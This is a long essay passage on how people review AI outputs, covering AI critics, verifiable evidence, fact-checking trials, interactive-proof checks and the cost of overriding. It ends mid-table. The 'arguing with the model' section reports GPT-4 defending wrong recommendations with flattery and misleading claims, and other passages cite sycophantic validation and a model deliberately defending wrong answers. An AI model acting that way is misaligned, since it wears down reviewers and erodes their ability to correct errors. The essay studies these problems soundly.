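A critic can point out flaws in an answer without supplying a whole rival answer. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes parts of a program and comments on what is wrong with them. To create training data, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into AI-written code and describe each one. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that people would rank highly. Because the programmers knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a good critique from one that merely sounded good.

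CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, it also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so errors that CriticGPT missed may have been more likely to stay missed.

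McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second person looked at the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison overstates how much a critique helps someone reading a given answer, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. That selection is still useful to an organisation that can't recheck everything.

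A critic that makes more claims finds more errors but also raises more false alarms, each of which takes a reviewer time to check. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they didn't know which setting was best. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a 2025 test on 91 confirmed errors in published scientific papers. No model found more than 21.1% of them or had precision above 6.1%, so there were at least 15 other reports for each confirmed error. Those models are old, but the results show how checking a list of flaws can take more time than the paper justifies.

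OpenAI has since put AI critics into daily use. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025), one of CriticGPT's creators, reported that an AI reviewer examined every code change proposed inside the company and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's work, the company chose to raise fewer false alarms even though this meant missing more errors. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. This suggests they found many comments useful, though a developer may also change code because that is quicker than arguing. Trębacz also warned that developers may come to rely on the AI reviewer too much. They could easily take a lack of comments as approval.

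Newer models still invent flaws. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers on the text of scientific papers without the figures, and some reviewers criticised specific details of figures they had never seen. These comments were rare but sounded like normal peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, used a second model to look for problems in AI-written reviews and then inspected the suspicious ones themselves. The second model didn't receive the papers, so it could hardly have told an invented flaw from a real one.

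Some objections are much easier to confirm than others. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One AI reviewer noticed that a paper gave some numbers in the wrong order, which made a heart rate physiologically impossible. Anyone with the paper could confirm that. A scientist answered another criticism by saying that the paper's goal may have been only to approach an existing level of accuracy with less computation. A reviewer has to understand that goal to dismiss the criticism.

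Even a correct list can narrow a reviewer's search, as the highlights in code may have done. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence while influencing which issues human supervisors examine.

### Comparing the AI's answer with the reviewer's own

Reviewers can also supply an alternative themselves. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 US doctors worked through written cases based on real patients. In one group, the doctors first gave their own diagnoses and next steps, then pasted them into a customised version of GPT-4. The AI gave its own analysis and a table of the diagnoses, showing who had proposed each one and what supported or contradicted it. The doctors could then revise their answers. In the other group, the doctors saw the AI's analysis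 before giving their own, and the comparison was optional.

Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored 75% at first and 82% after revising. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. When doctors revised their answers, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

It isn't clear how much the comparison contributed. Every group that saw the AI's answers also had access to the comparison, and a doctor can gain a lot by copying an AI that scores 87%. An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot, which Everett and colleagues take as evidence for their design. But 32% of the doctors in that trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new trial. The group with the optional comparison also did at least as well as the group whose workflow included it.

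The AI's opinion wasn't fully independent either, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them. When it hadn't seen them, its list included all three diagnoses that another doctor had given for the same case only 3% of the time. Some of the agreement in the table therefore came from the AI repeating the doctor's opinion. A designer could avoid this by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI had finished.

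### When the right answer is missing

Switching to an alternative answer corrects an error only if the alternative is right. Suppose an AI's first answer is right 95% of the time, its second answer is right 2% of the time, and neither is right the other 3% of the time. Out of 100 outputs, switching to the second answer can correct at most two. A reviewer who also switches away from three of the 95 right answers introduces more errors than they fix.

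A wrong alternative can still be useful if it is close to the right answer. Xu and colleagues looked at low-confidence questions for which both suggestions were wrong. On 18 of them, most people found the right answer anyway, often because one suggestion was nearly right and easy to correct. On another 15, most people had been right without help but were wrong with the suggestions. Even when one suggestion was right, there were 20 questions on which most people didn't choose it. In some of the datasets, the right answer was often listed second, and people seemed to favour the first.

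A poorly argued alternative can also make a wrong answer look better. For one house in the experiment by Le and colleagues, all the evidence shown supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the price was actually high. The same model had produced the evidence for every option, so its mistake about the house also weakened the case for the right answer. Many participants in the study by Si and colleagues chose the answer whose argument seemed stronger, which works only if the model argues better for the truth. None of these experiments deliberately varied the quality of the alternative, so the size of this effect is unknown.

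One response is to get objections from a different model. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers and found that different models caught surprisingly different errors. But *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites evidence that AI reviews overlap with one another much more than human reviews do, so even a group of models might miss whole categories of error. The planted-error test also didn't measure how many false alarms each extra model would add.

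## The case for checkable claims and evidence

An objection from a second model is useful only if the reviewer can check whether it is right, as anyone with the paper could check the impossible heart rate. The same standard should apply to the AI's original answer. A reviewer should be able to test that answer without trusting the model that wrote it, that model's stated confidence or another model's opinion.

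If checks are quick enough, the reviewer doesn't need to know where errors are likely, so the AI doesn't need to state its confidence. In the earlier example, a 2-minute check was worthwhile only if the chance of error was above about 5.6%. If each claim comes with the passage or test that settles it, and a check takes 30 seconds, the threshold falls to about 1.4%. The reviewer then checks everything, including outputs with only a 2% chance of error. Errors get through in 2% of outputs, compared with 3% when the reviewer checked only flagged outputs, and the average loss per output falls from 4.1 minutes to 3.7.

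### Explanations that let people verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation can help someone decide whether to take an AI's advice only if it lets them verify the answer. Researchers had hoped that explanations would produce *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, but they mostly didn't. Fok and Weld argue that this is because most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, when the reviewer needs to know whether the answer is right. An explanation that doesn't reflect the AI's real reasoning can still be useful if it lets the reviewer verify the result.

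The paper gives two examples in which an AI explains its answer by highlighting text. In one, the AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that says so, which lets a reader confirm the answer. In the other, it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The review goes on to call the film terrible, but a reader couldn't learn that from the highlighted words.

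Like the first example, mazes and many problems in computer science are slow to solve but quick to check. Finding out whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbours match can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border. Even a bad AI can help with such problems. Fok and Weld imagine one that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. If its explanations let people recognise its right answers perfectly, a person who scores 80% alone would score 82% with its help.

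Fok and Weld compiled 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier studies. They judged that five of these, including the highlighted mazes, let people verify the AI's answer. All five produced complementary performance, meaning that people working with the AI did better than either did alone. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people also achieved it when they saw just the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is very clean, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and some of those decisions were close. For example, they counted a written rationale for questions about long documents as uncheckable in one study, but an interactive rationale for similar questions as checkable in another.

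Their account also implies that many tasks can't benefit much from explanations. No explanation lets a judge verify today that a defendant will commit another crime next year. Even in a maze, checking the AI's path can confirm its answer but may not refute it. If the path goes through a wall, the AI's argument is wrong, but a different path might still lead to the same exit. A reviewer who rejects the exit along with the path may be rejecting a right answer.

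### What makes a claim cheap to refute

A claim has to be specific before anyone can refute it. "Strong growth" fits almost any positive number, so the output should give a figure, such as "growth of 15%". Each claim should also stand alone, so that the reviewer can judge it without first accepting the sentences around it. It should point to its source, preferably to a line, a page or a test that the reviewer can run, because searching a long document for the right passage can take most of the checking time. Finally, one counterexample or false step should be enough to refute the claim. For example, a single payment made after 30 days disproves "every customer paid within 30 days" but not "customers tend to pay on time".

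Consider an AI report that summarises a company's accounts for an auditor: "Sales grew strongly this year, mainly because of new customers." With invented figures, the AI could have written this instead:

| Claim | Source | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales rose from $40 million in 2024 to $46 million in 2025 | Income statement, first line | A different figure for either year |
| Customers who first bought in 2025 accounted for $4 million of the increase | Sales ledger, new accounts | A different total for those accounts |
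| No existing customer bought over $1 million more than in 2024 | Sales ledger, existing accounts | One customer who did |

Suppose the auditor finds an existing customer who bought $3 million more than the year before. The auditor can reject the report by citing that line of the ledger, and the rejection is credible because a manager who has never met the auditor can look the line up. With the original sentence, the auditor could only have said that "mainly" seemed too strong, and the report's defenders could have replied that it seemed fine to them.

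Psychologists who study groups call a solution *demonstrable* if someone who has found it can convince the others that it is right. As Fok and Weld recount, this requires a shared set of rules, enough information, listeners who can recognise a correct solution, and a person with the ability, motivation and time to present it. Reviewers in a hurry are most likely to lack the time, but a counterexample takes very little time to present.

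The $3 million customer disproves the claim in the last row but not the original sentence, since new customers could still account for most of the growth if other existing customers bought less. The report needs a correction, but perhaps not a new conclusion. The rewriting also gives the auditor three things to check instead of one, so it saves effort only if each is much quicker to check than the vague sentence was.

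### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed test of this approach. The researchers studied 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority as the fact-checker's confidence.

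An illustrative output shows how the quotations can help a reader question a verdict. The fact-checker split a sentence about strawberries into the claims that they are a source of vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of the daily need. It judged both accurate, with 95% confidence, because 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 milligrams of vitamin C and an adult needs 40 a day. But another of its quotations gave the usual range as 5 to 50 milligrams, and at the bottom of that range 100 grams would supply an eighth of the daily need. A reader who saw only the verdict and the confidence would have no reason to ask whether the second claim holds for all strawberries.

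The AI fact-checker classified 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for an individual working without it. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI scored 60.5%, while the majority vote of several people scored 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the 89.3% may be slightly too high.

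They then asked whether the AI could help people with the very sentences it found hard. They compared ten conditions, one without help and nine with different parts of the AI's output, with about 72 people in each. Three of the conditions show the main result:

| What people saw | Correct on the 280 sentences | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
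| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is estimated from the other figures. The reasoning and verdicts made people much better at accepting what the AI got right and much worse at catching its mistakes. With the evidence-only display, people improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. This may be because the AI had often found good sources and then misread them.

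Adding the AI's confidence to its reasoning and verdicts didn't prevent the harm. Showing the verdict and confidence without evidence also made people worse at catching errors, while the verdict alone had no clear effect. Search results without selected quotations hardly changed accuracy (68.7%), so selecting quotations seems to have mattered. People who saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts scored 64.9%, and they had twice as much text to read as in any other condition.

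The evidence-only display was the only one of the nine that clearly beat working without help, but this result isn't very secure. Its p-value was 0.023, and with nine comparisons, the chance that at least one would look that good by luck is up to about one in five. When Jain and colleagues offered other participants a bonus for accuracy, people with the evidence scored 72.4% and people without it scored 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance.

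Every kind of help made people slower, and the search results and quotations slowed them more than some of the other displays did, perhaps because people were visiting the linked pages. In terms of the inequality, the evidence raised both d, the chance of finding an error, and c.

To get several ratings for each sentence, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only condition with a larger group and took majority votes. The combined system then reached 91.3%. But this group could include people who had taken part before, and practice turned out to matter a great deal. In a final round with more experienced participants, the advantage of the evidence had almost disappeared:

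| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Overall accuracy, earlier rounds | Overall accuracy, final round |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| People without help | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| People with evidence only | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| People with the AI's full output | not measured | 88.9% |

Some of the earlier gain from 89.3% to 91.3% was therefore probably due to practice. On the uncertain sentences, individuals without help improved from 67.3% to 74.1%. People who saw the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, scored only 70.0%. So practised people no longer benefited from the AI's evidence, but its conclusions could still mislead them.

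### Passages, explanations and whole documents

Two studies from 2026 also placed supporting material next to an AI's answer. They seem to disagree about whether AI explanations do harm.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check 15 answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were plausible mistakes that the researchers had asked a model to write. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

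| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct overall | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Accepted a wrong answer (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Rejected a right answer (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The estimates are calculated from the other averages, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was similar across the groups, but their mistakes differed greatly. People with explanations were fast but accepted most of the wrong answers, even though the explanations sometimes gave reasons against them. People with passages caught the most wrong answers and were quicker than those with the full article, but they rejected more correct answers. If 5% of the answers were wrong, they would wrongly reject about 15 of every 100 answers, compared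 with about 9 for people with the full article.

The passages and explanations were less helpful when an answer drew on several parts of the article. For simple answers, such as where a study took place, accuracy didn't depend on the supporting material. For lists and summaries, people did better with the full article than with the explanation. They also scored somewhat higher with the full article than with the passages, though that difference could be chance. This analysis was exploratory, but the wrong answers suggest why the pattern might be real. One answer put a Scottish study in Alberta, which a reader can reject after seeing a single paragraph that mentions Scotland. Another listed recommendations the article never made, including restrictions on hunting permits. A reader can't confidently reject that answer from three paragraphs, because the recommendations could appear elsewhere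 in the article.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess. Everyone saw an AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. Two of the three groups also saw an explanation that quoted the documents. For each claim, people chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

Almost everyone looked at the evidence, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Unlike in the study by Irons and colleagues, explanations didn't make people significantly more likely to rely on wrong verdicts. People relied on wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1% with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. But explanations reduced checking. 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with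 55% to 57% in the groups that had one.

An explanation probably does less harm beside the evidence than in place of it. Irons and colleagues gave the explanation group no access to the article, so those participants had nothing to compare the explanation with. Participants in the study by Warren and colleagues could notice when an explanation misread a document, and some said they did. Access to the evidence can't be the only factor, because people in the DeepMind experiment had the quotations in front of them and still followed the AI's mistaken reasoning. Warren and colleagues had no group that saw evidence without a verdict, so comparing their groups, which all saw the verdict and certainty, wouldn't show whether these were already leading people astray.

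### Unread, selected and missing evidence

One objection is that people won't read the evidence and will trust the answer more because it is there. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a website their own questions, and it returned answers from ChatGPT with no citations, one or five. Some participants got citations to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got random links from previous participants' questions.

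Ding and colleagues found that people rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, even when the links were random, though random links earned less trust than relevant ones. Five citations earned no more trust than one. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and "checking" meant moving the mouse over a number to reveal a web address. They reported less trust in the answers they checked, but it isn't clear whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they were already suspicious. The study measured trust, not whether anyone acted on an answer. Still, displaying citations this way is hardly a safeguard, since it makes errors more believable and participants left about nine in ten answers unchecked.

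The contrast with *Show me the evidence* suggests that placement matters. With a numbered link, the reader has to leave the page and search another one, while Warren and colleagues put the text one click away. Their participants' task was also to judge claims, so placement alone doesn't explain the difference between 10% and 64%. A designer who wants people to use the evidence should at least quote the relevant passage next to the claim.

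People who do read the evidence see only what the AI has selected. Jain and colleagues used a program to confirm that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, but such a program can't check whether the source is reliable or whether the next paragraph contradicts the statement. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia on both sides of the Joe Torre question. Warren and colleagues warn that explanations built from cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive. In their study, which removed the names of the sources, some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of quality. A link to the full document lets a suspicious reader check the context, but doing so takes much of the effort that the quotation was supposed to save.

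Omissions are harder to catch, because there is no claim to refute. The note on the faulty retry loop could contain three specific, well-sourced and true statements about its timing. If none of them covers running two copies of the program, the reviewer can check all three and still approve the code that causes the double payment.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that answers food scientists' questions from a large database of published findings. In one example, someone asked an early version why spinach is good for gout. The system looked up gout but failed to recognise spinach as a search term, and the only sign of the error was a missing row in a table. The finished tool shows people the evidence before the answer and lets them trace and correct what it searched for. Six people with food-science experience tried it, and some noticed from their own knowledge that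 the database was incomplete. But Lee and colleagues conclude that users cannot verify information that is missing from both the retrieved results and their own knowledge.

A reviewer can reduce this risk by deciding what to check before seeing the AI's account. If the requirements for any payment code include "no customer pays twice, whichever copy of the program retries", the reviewer can easily notice when the account doesn't address that point.

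### What a series of checks can guarantee

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out how much a reviewer can conclude from checks like these. They borrow from *interactive proofs*, a theory from the 1980s in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier. The verifier can't redo the prover's work, but can ask questions that are likely to expose a false claim.

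In the main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser writes a complete list of requirements before the conversation begins, so the AI can't leave any out. One requirement is that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. If the records show a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the organiser can reject the schedule at once, and anyone with the records can confirm why.

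Accepting the schedule takes more work. The organiser draws requirements at random and compares each with the records. If the list has J requirements and the schedule violates at least one of them, a random draw finds a violation with a probability of at least 1/J. People make mistakes, so let h be the lowest probability that the organiser carries out a check correctly. Then

chance that a faulty schedule passes n checks ≤ (1 − h/J)ⁿ

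The organiser sets an acceptable level of risk in advance, such as 5%, and accepts the output only when this bound has fallen below that level. If any check fails, the organiser rejects the output. The guarantee holds whatever the AI says, even if it adapts its lies to earlier questions.

The guarantee can require many checks. With 100 requirements and an organiser who is right 90% of the time, bringing the risk below 5% takes 332 passed checks. Going through the list once would take 100 checks and catch a lone conflict 90% of the time. Extra checks also make it more likely that a good schedule is rejected by mistake. The guaranteed minimum chance that a good schedule passes all 332 is 0.9^332, which is practically zero.

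Random checks work much better when each has a good chance of exposing an error. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, a reviewer can pick a random list of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same list. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half of the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes in these small calculations than in a full multiplication. On that assumption, a reviewer who runs five checks accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a reviewer who redoes the multiplication once. The five checks also lead the reviewer to accept a right product at least 91.1% of the time, compared with 93.8% for redoing the multiplication. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assume, a reviewer who redid it once would accept a wrong product at most 3.4%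 of the time, almost as low as with the five checks, and a right product at least 96.6% of the time.

The case therefore depends on h, which nobody has measured. It has to be a lower limit that holds at every point in the review, including just after the AI has given an accurate answer in a deliberately confusing form, so an average success rate across reviewers isn't enough. The organiser also needs the right list of requirements and reliable records, because a schedule can satisfy every recorded requirement and still fail if Lee's availability is out of date.

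Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, choosing its own questions instead of following prescribed checks. When the answering model deliberately defended wrong answers to difficult science questions, the questioner accepted 6.1% of them. It accepted 9.1% when the answering model was told that it faced a smaller model and should stay convincing. The same pair did worse on a harder test without deliberate deception, where the questioner accepted 32% of wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of right ones. So asking an AI follow-up questions does not replace checks that a wrong answer is likely to fail.

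The protocol also rejects a claim if the reviewer runs out of time before enough checks have passed, whereas busy reviewers usually approve by default. But such a rejection isn't credible in the way that Lee's overlapping sessions are, because it shows only that the reviewer didn't finish. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the interface could report whether a claim was rejected because time ran out.

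## The case for making overriding easier

Flags, alternatives and evidence mostly help before a check fails. After that, the reviewer knows the output is wrong but still has to stop it. Someone who has found the double payment in the retry loop may approve the change anyway if rejecting it means an afternoon of extra work, an argument or blame for a late release.

The decision model gives a stronger version of this argument. The reviewer's gain from looking for an error is p × d × (L − r), and so far L, the loss from a wrong acceptance, has been larger than r, the burden of rejecting. But r can exceed L for a reviewer who bears only a small part of the company's loss. Suppose the reviewer bears 30 of the 100 minutes lost, and a rejection takes 40. L − r is then −10, so no value of p or d can make the gain positive, and the reviewer wouldn't check even if checking took no time. A reviewer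 who found the error by accident would do best to keep quiet. Better flags, alternatives and evidence can't change that, so the company has to lower r or make the reviewer bear more of the company's loss.

Reviewers find it harder to reject an AI output when they have to correct it, write down their reasons, argue with the model or risk blame. These burdens need different fixes. Researchers have studied all four, mostly outside software.

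### Clicks and corrections

Even a little extra effort changes what people accept. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with one value, and marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values and included the kinds of error that language models had made on the same task. A random half of the participants also had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect. This took little effort, because the right value was often in the table on the same screen.

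People who had to supply corrections flagged fewer values than people who only had to flag errors. They accepted more of the wrong values and rejected fewer of the right ones, but they were no less accurate overall. They judged 68% of the values correctly, compared with 66% for the other group, and that small advantage disappeared in an analysis that controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent.

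These scores cover the last seven tables, four with a wrong value and three with a correct one. Accuracy rose by two points even though people missed more errors, so the rate at which they rejected correct values must have fallen by roughly five points or more. The extra work therefore also seems to have prevented some mistaken rejections. Someone who looks for a better value and finds only the AI's may realise that the AI was right. This effect would matter more with a more accurate AI, because reviewers would see more correct outputs that they could reject by mistake.

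Some people in the experiment may have noticed a wrong value and let it pass to avoid typing, while others may have looked less carefully because they expected extra work if they found an error. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that people knowingly accepted errors. Similarly, survey researchers have long seen people give answers that spare them follow-up questions.

Lack of knowledge was a bigger obstacle than the extra typing. People caught 82% of the values with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the values that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were on the screen. Making it easier to object doesn't help a reviewer who can't see the problem. A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People who had said in an earlier survey that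 they were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct the ones the first group flags. Suppose that writing the fix takes up 30 of the 40 minutes needed to reject the retry loop. If a colleague or the coding agent writes it instead, rejecting the loop takes the reviewer only 10 minutes. Looking for an error then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 90 = 2.7 minutes instead of 1.8, which is again more than the 2 minutes a check takes. The company still pays for the fix, but the reviewer no longer has a reason to avoid it.

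When flagging an output takes no effort, weak objections also get through, and somebody has to deal with them. A designer could ask reviewers to click on the table cell or line of code they object to. This is quicker than writing a correction, and it shows the next person where to start.

### Written reasons and blocked overrides

Hospitals have much longer experience with people overriding computers. When a doctor orders a risky combination of drugs, the ordering system shows a warning, which doctors frequently dismiss. Researchers have therefore tried to make overriding harder. This section considers the opposite remedy, but their work shows how strongly the effort of overriding affects decisions.

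A trial led by Brian Strom, published in 2010, tested a near-absolute block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two medical centres in Philadelphia to the block or to standard practice. After 57.2% of alerts, clinicians who met the block dropped the order, meaning that they didn't place it again within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the standard-practice group.

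The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. Penn Medicine reported that none of them was harmed. Clinicians dropped 111 of the 194 orders that triggered the block, compared with about 26 at the control group's rate. That is about one known delay for every 21 extra orders that the block prevented. Such delays seem to be unusual among drug alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing, and it singled out the Philadelphia delays as an exception.

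Asking for a reason is milder than blocking the order. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested this and two other interventions with 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, on visits for respiratory infections that don't call for antibiotics. The first asked clinicians who wanted to prescribe an antibiotic to type a justification, which went into the patient's record. The second suggested other treatments on the ordering screen. The third emailed clinicians a comparison of their prescribing with that of "top performers", who had the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing. Each practice received none, some or all of the interventions for 18 months.

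| Intervention | Antibiotic rate at start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Clinicians dropped many of these orders rather than type a reason. But according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, inappropriate prescribing rose again in the year after the prompts were removed, and only the peer-comparison group was still doing better than the controls.

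Both trials show that people override less when overriding takes more effort. They don't show that making overrides harder would improve the review of AI outputs, because the researchers had picked rules that were nearly always right. A clinician who decided against prescribing an antibiotic for a cold was almost certainly making a better decision, but a reviewer who drops an objection to AI-written code may be letting an error through.

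The earlier numbers give a rough test of whether reviewers should have to justify a rejection. If the requirement deters a correct rejection, the missed error wastes 100 minutes, but the reviewer saves the 20 minutes that rejecting would have taken, for a net loss of 80. If it deters a wrong rejection, it saves 20 minutes. The requirement therefore has to prevent more than four wrong rejections for each correct one it deters. That is plausible for antibiotics prescribed for colds, but much less plausible for an experienced programmer reviewing payment code.

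Written reasons make a rejection more credible, and reviewers can sometimes give them with little effort. An auditor, for example, could click on the ledger line that contradicts a claim and submit that as the reason. A designer can also ask for reasons for acceptances as well as rejections, so that accepting no longer takes less paperwork. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system produced it. But a reviewer who accepts 19 outputs out of 20 would have to write 19 reasons for accepting for every reason for rejecting, and might soon be pasting in the same one.

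Peer comparison could easily backfire. If a hospital emailed radiologists to say that they override the AI more often than their colleagues do, the email would push them to agree with the AI, however accurate it was. Comparing how many of the AI's errors each radiologist missed would push them to override it more, but the hospital would have to know which outputs were wrong.

### Arguing with the model

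Unlike a form, a chatbot can reply when a reviewer questions its output. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies when the consultants questioned its answers.

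GPT-4 mostly defended its original recommendation, more intensely the harder consultants pushed. It first added statistics that supported its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and attempts at rapport. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion, then suggested the consultant hadn't provided any financial data. Randazzo thinks some people accept such answers because the argument has worn them down.

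Each of these replies adds to the time it takes to reject an output. If reading and answering one takes five minutes, three rounds raise r from 20 minutes to 35, which is past the point where checking stopped being worthwhile in the original example. A fluent defence can also make reviewers doubt themselves when they have correctly identified an error.

The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. Both points are fair. A consultant who asks for more justification of a business recommendation might want to hear the case for it, so it isn't necessarily a fault when the model supplies one. The findings Walsh describes also concern what GPT-4 wrote, not how often its replies persuaded consultants to keep a wrong answer. Still, reviewers are worse off if they have to win an argument before they can reject an output.

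Training the model to back down whenever someone objects wouldn't solve this. Suppose a reviewer challenges an output that has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the model concedes 80% of the time when it is wrong and 20% of the time when it is right, a concession raises the chance of error to 50%, and a refusal to concede lowers it to about 6%. If the model always concedes, the chance of error stays at 20%, just as it would if the model never conceded. The concession then gives the reviewer no grounds for rejecting the output.

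A model that always yields also makes wrong rejections more damaging, because it may replace a right answer with a wrong one when a reviewer mistakenly objects. User ratings are unlikely to expose this problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research finding that AI models validated users more often than people judging the same situations did, and that users preferred the more validating models and trusted them more.

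The most useful reply would be one the reviewer can check. For the retry loop, the coding agent could run a test in which two copies of the program repeat the same request, then report how many payments go through. The result would settle the dispute without anyone having to judge the agent's tone. The study's recommendations include checking facts outside the chat and running a separate AI critic. An interface could go further by letting a rejection take effect immediately and sending the model's reply to whoever handles the next version.

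### Blame for disagreeing

Radiologists face a more serious cost, because a patient can sue them for missing something that the AI found. In a 2025 study that Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or signs of lung cancer. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version of the case, and only the information about AI varied. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the full results:

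| What the jurors read about AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
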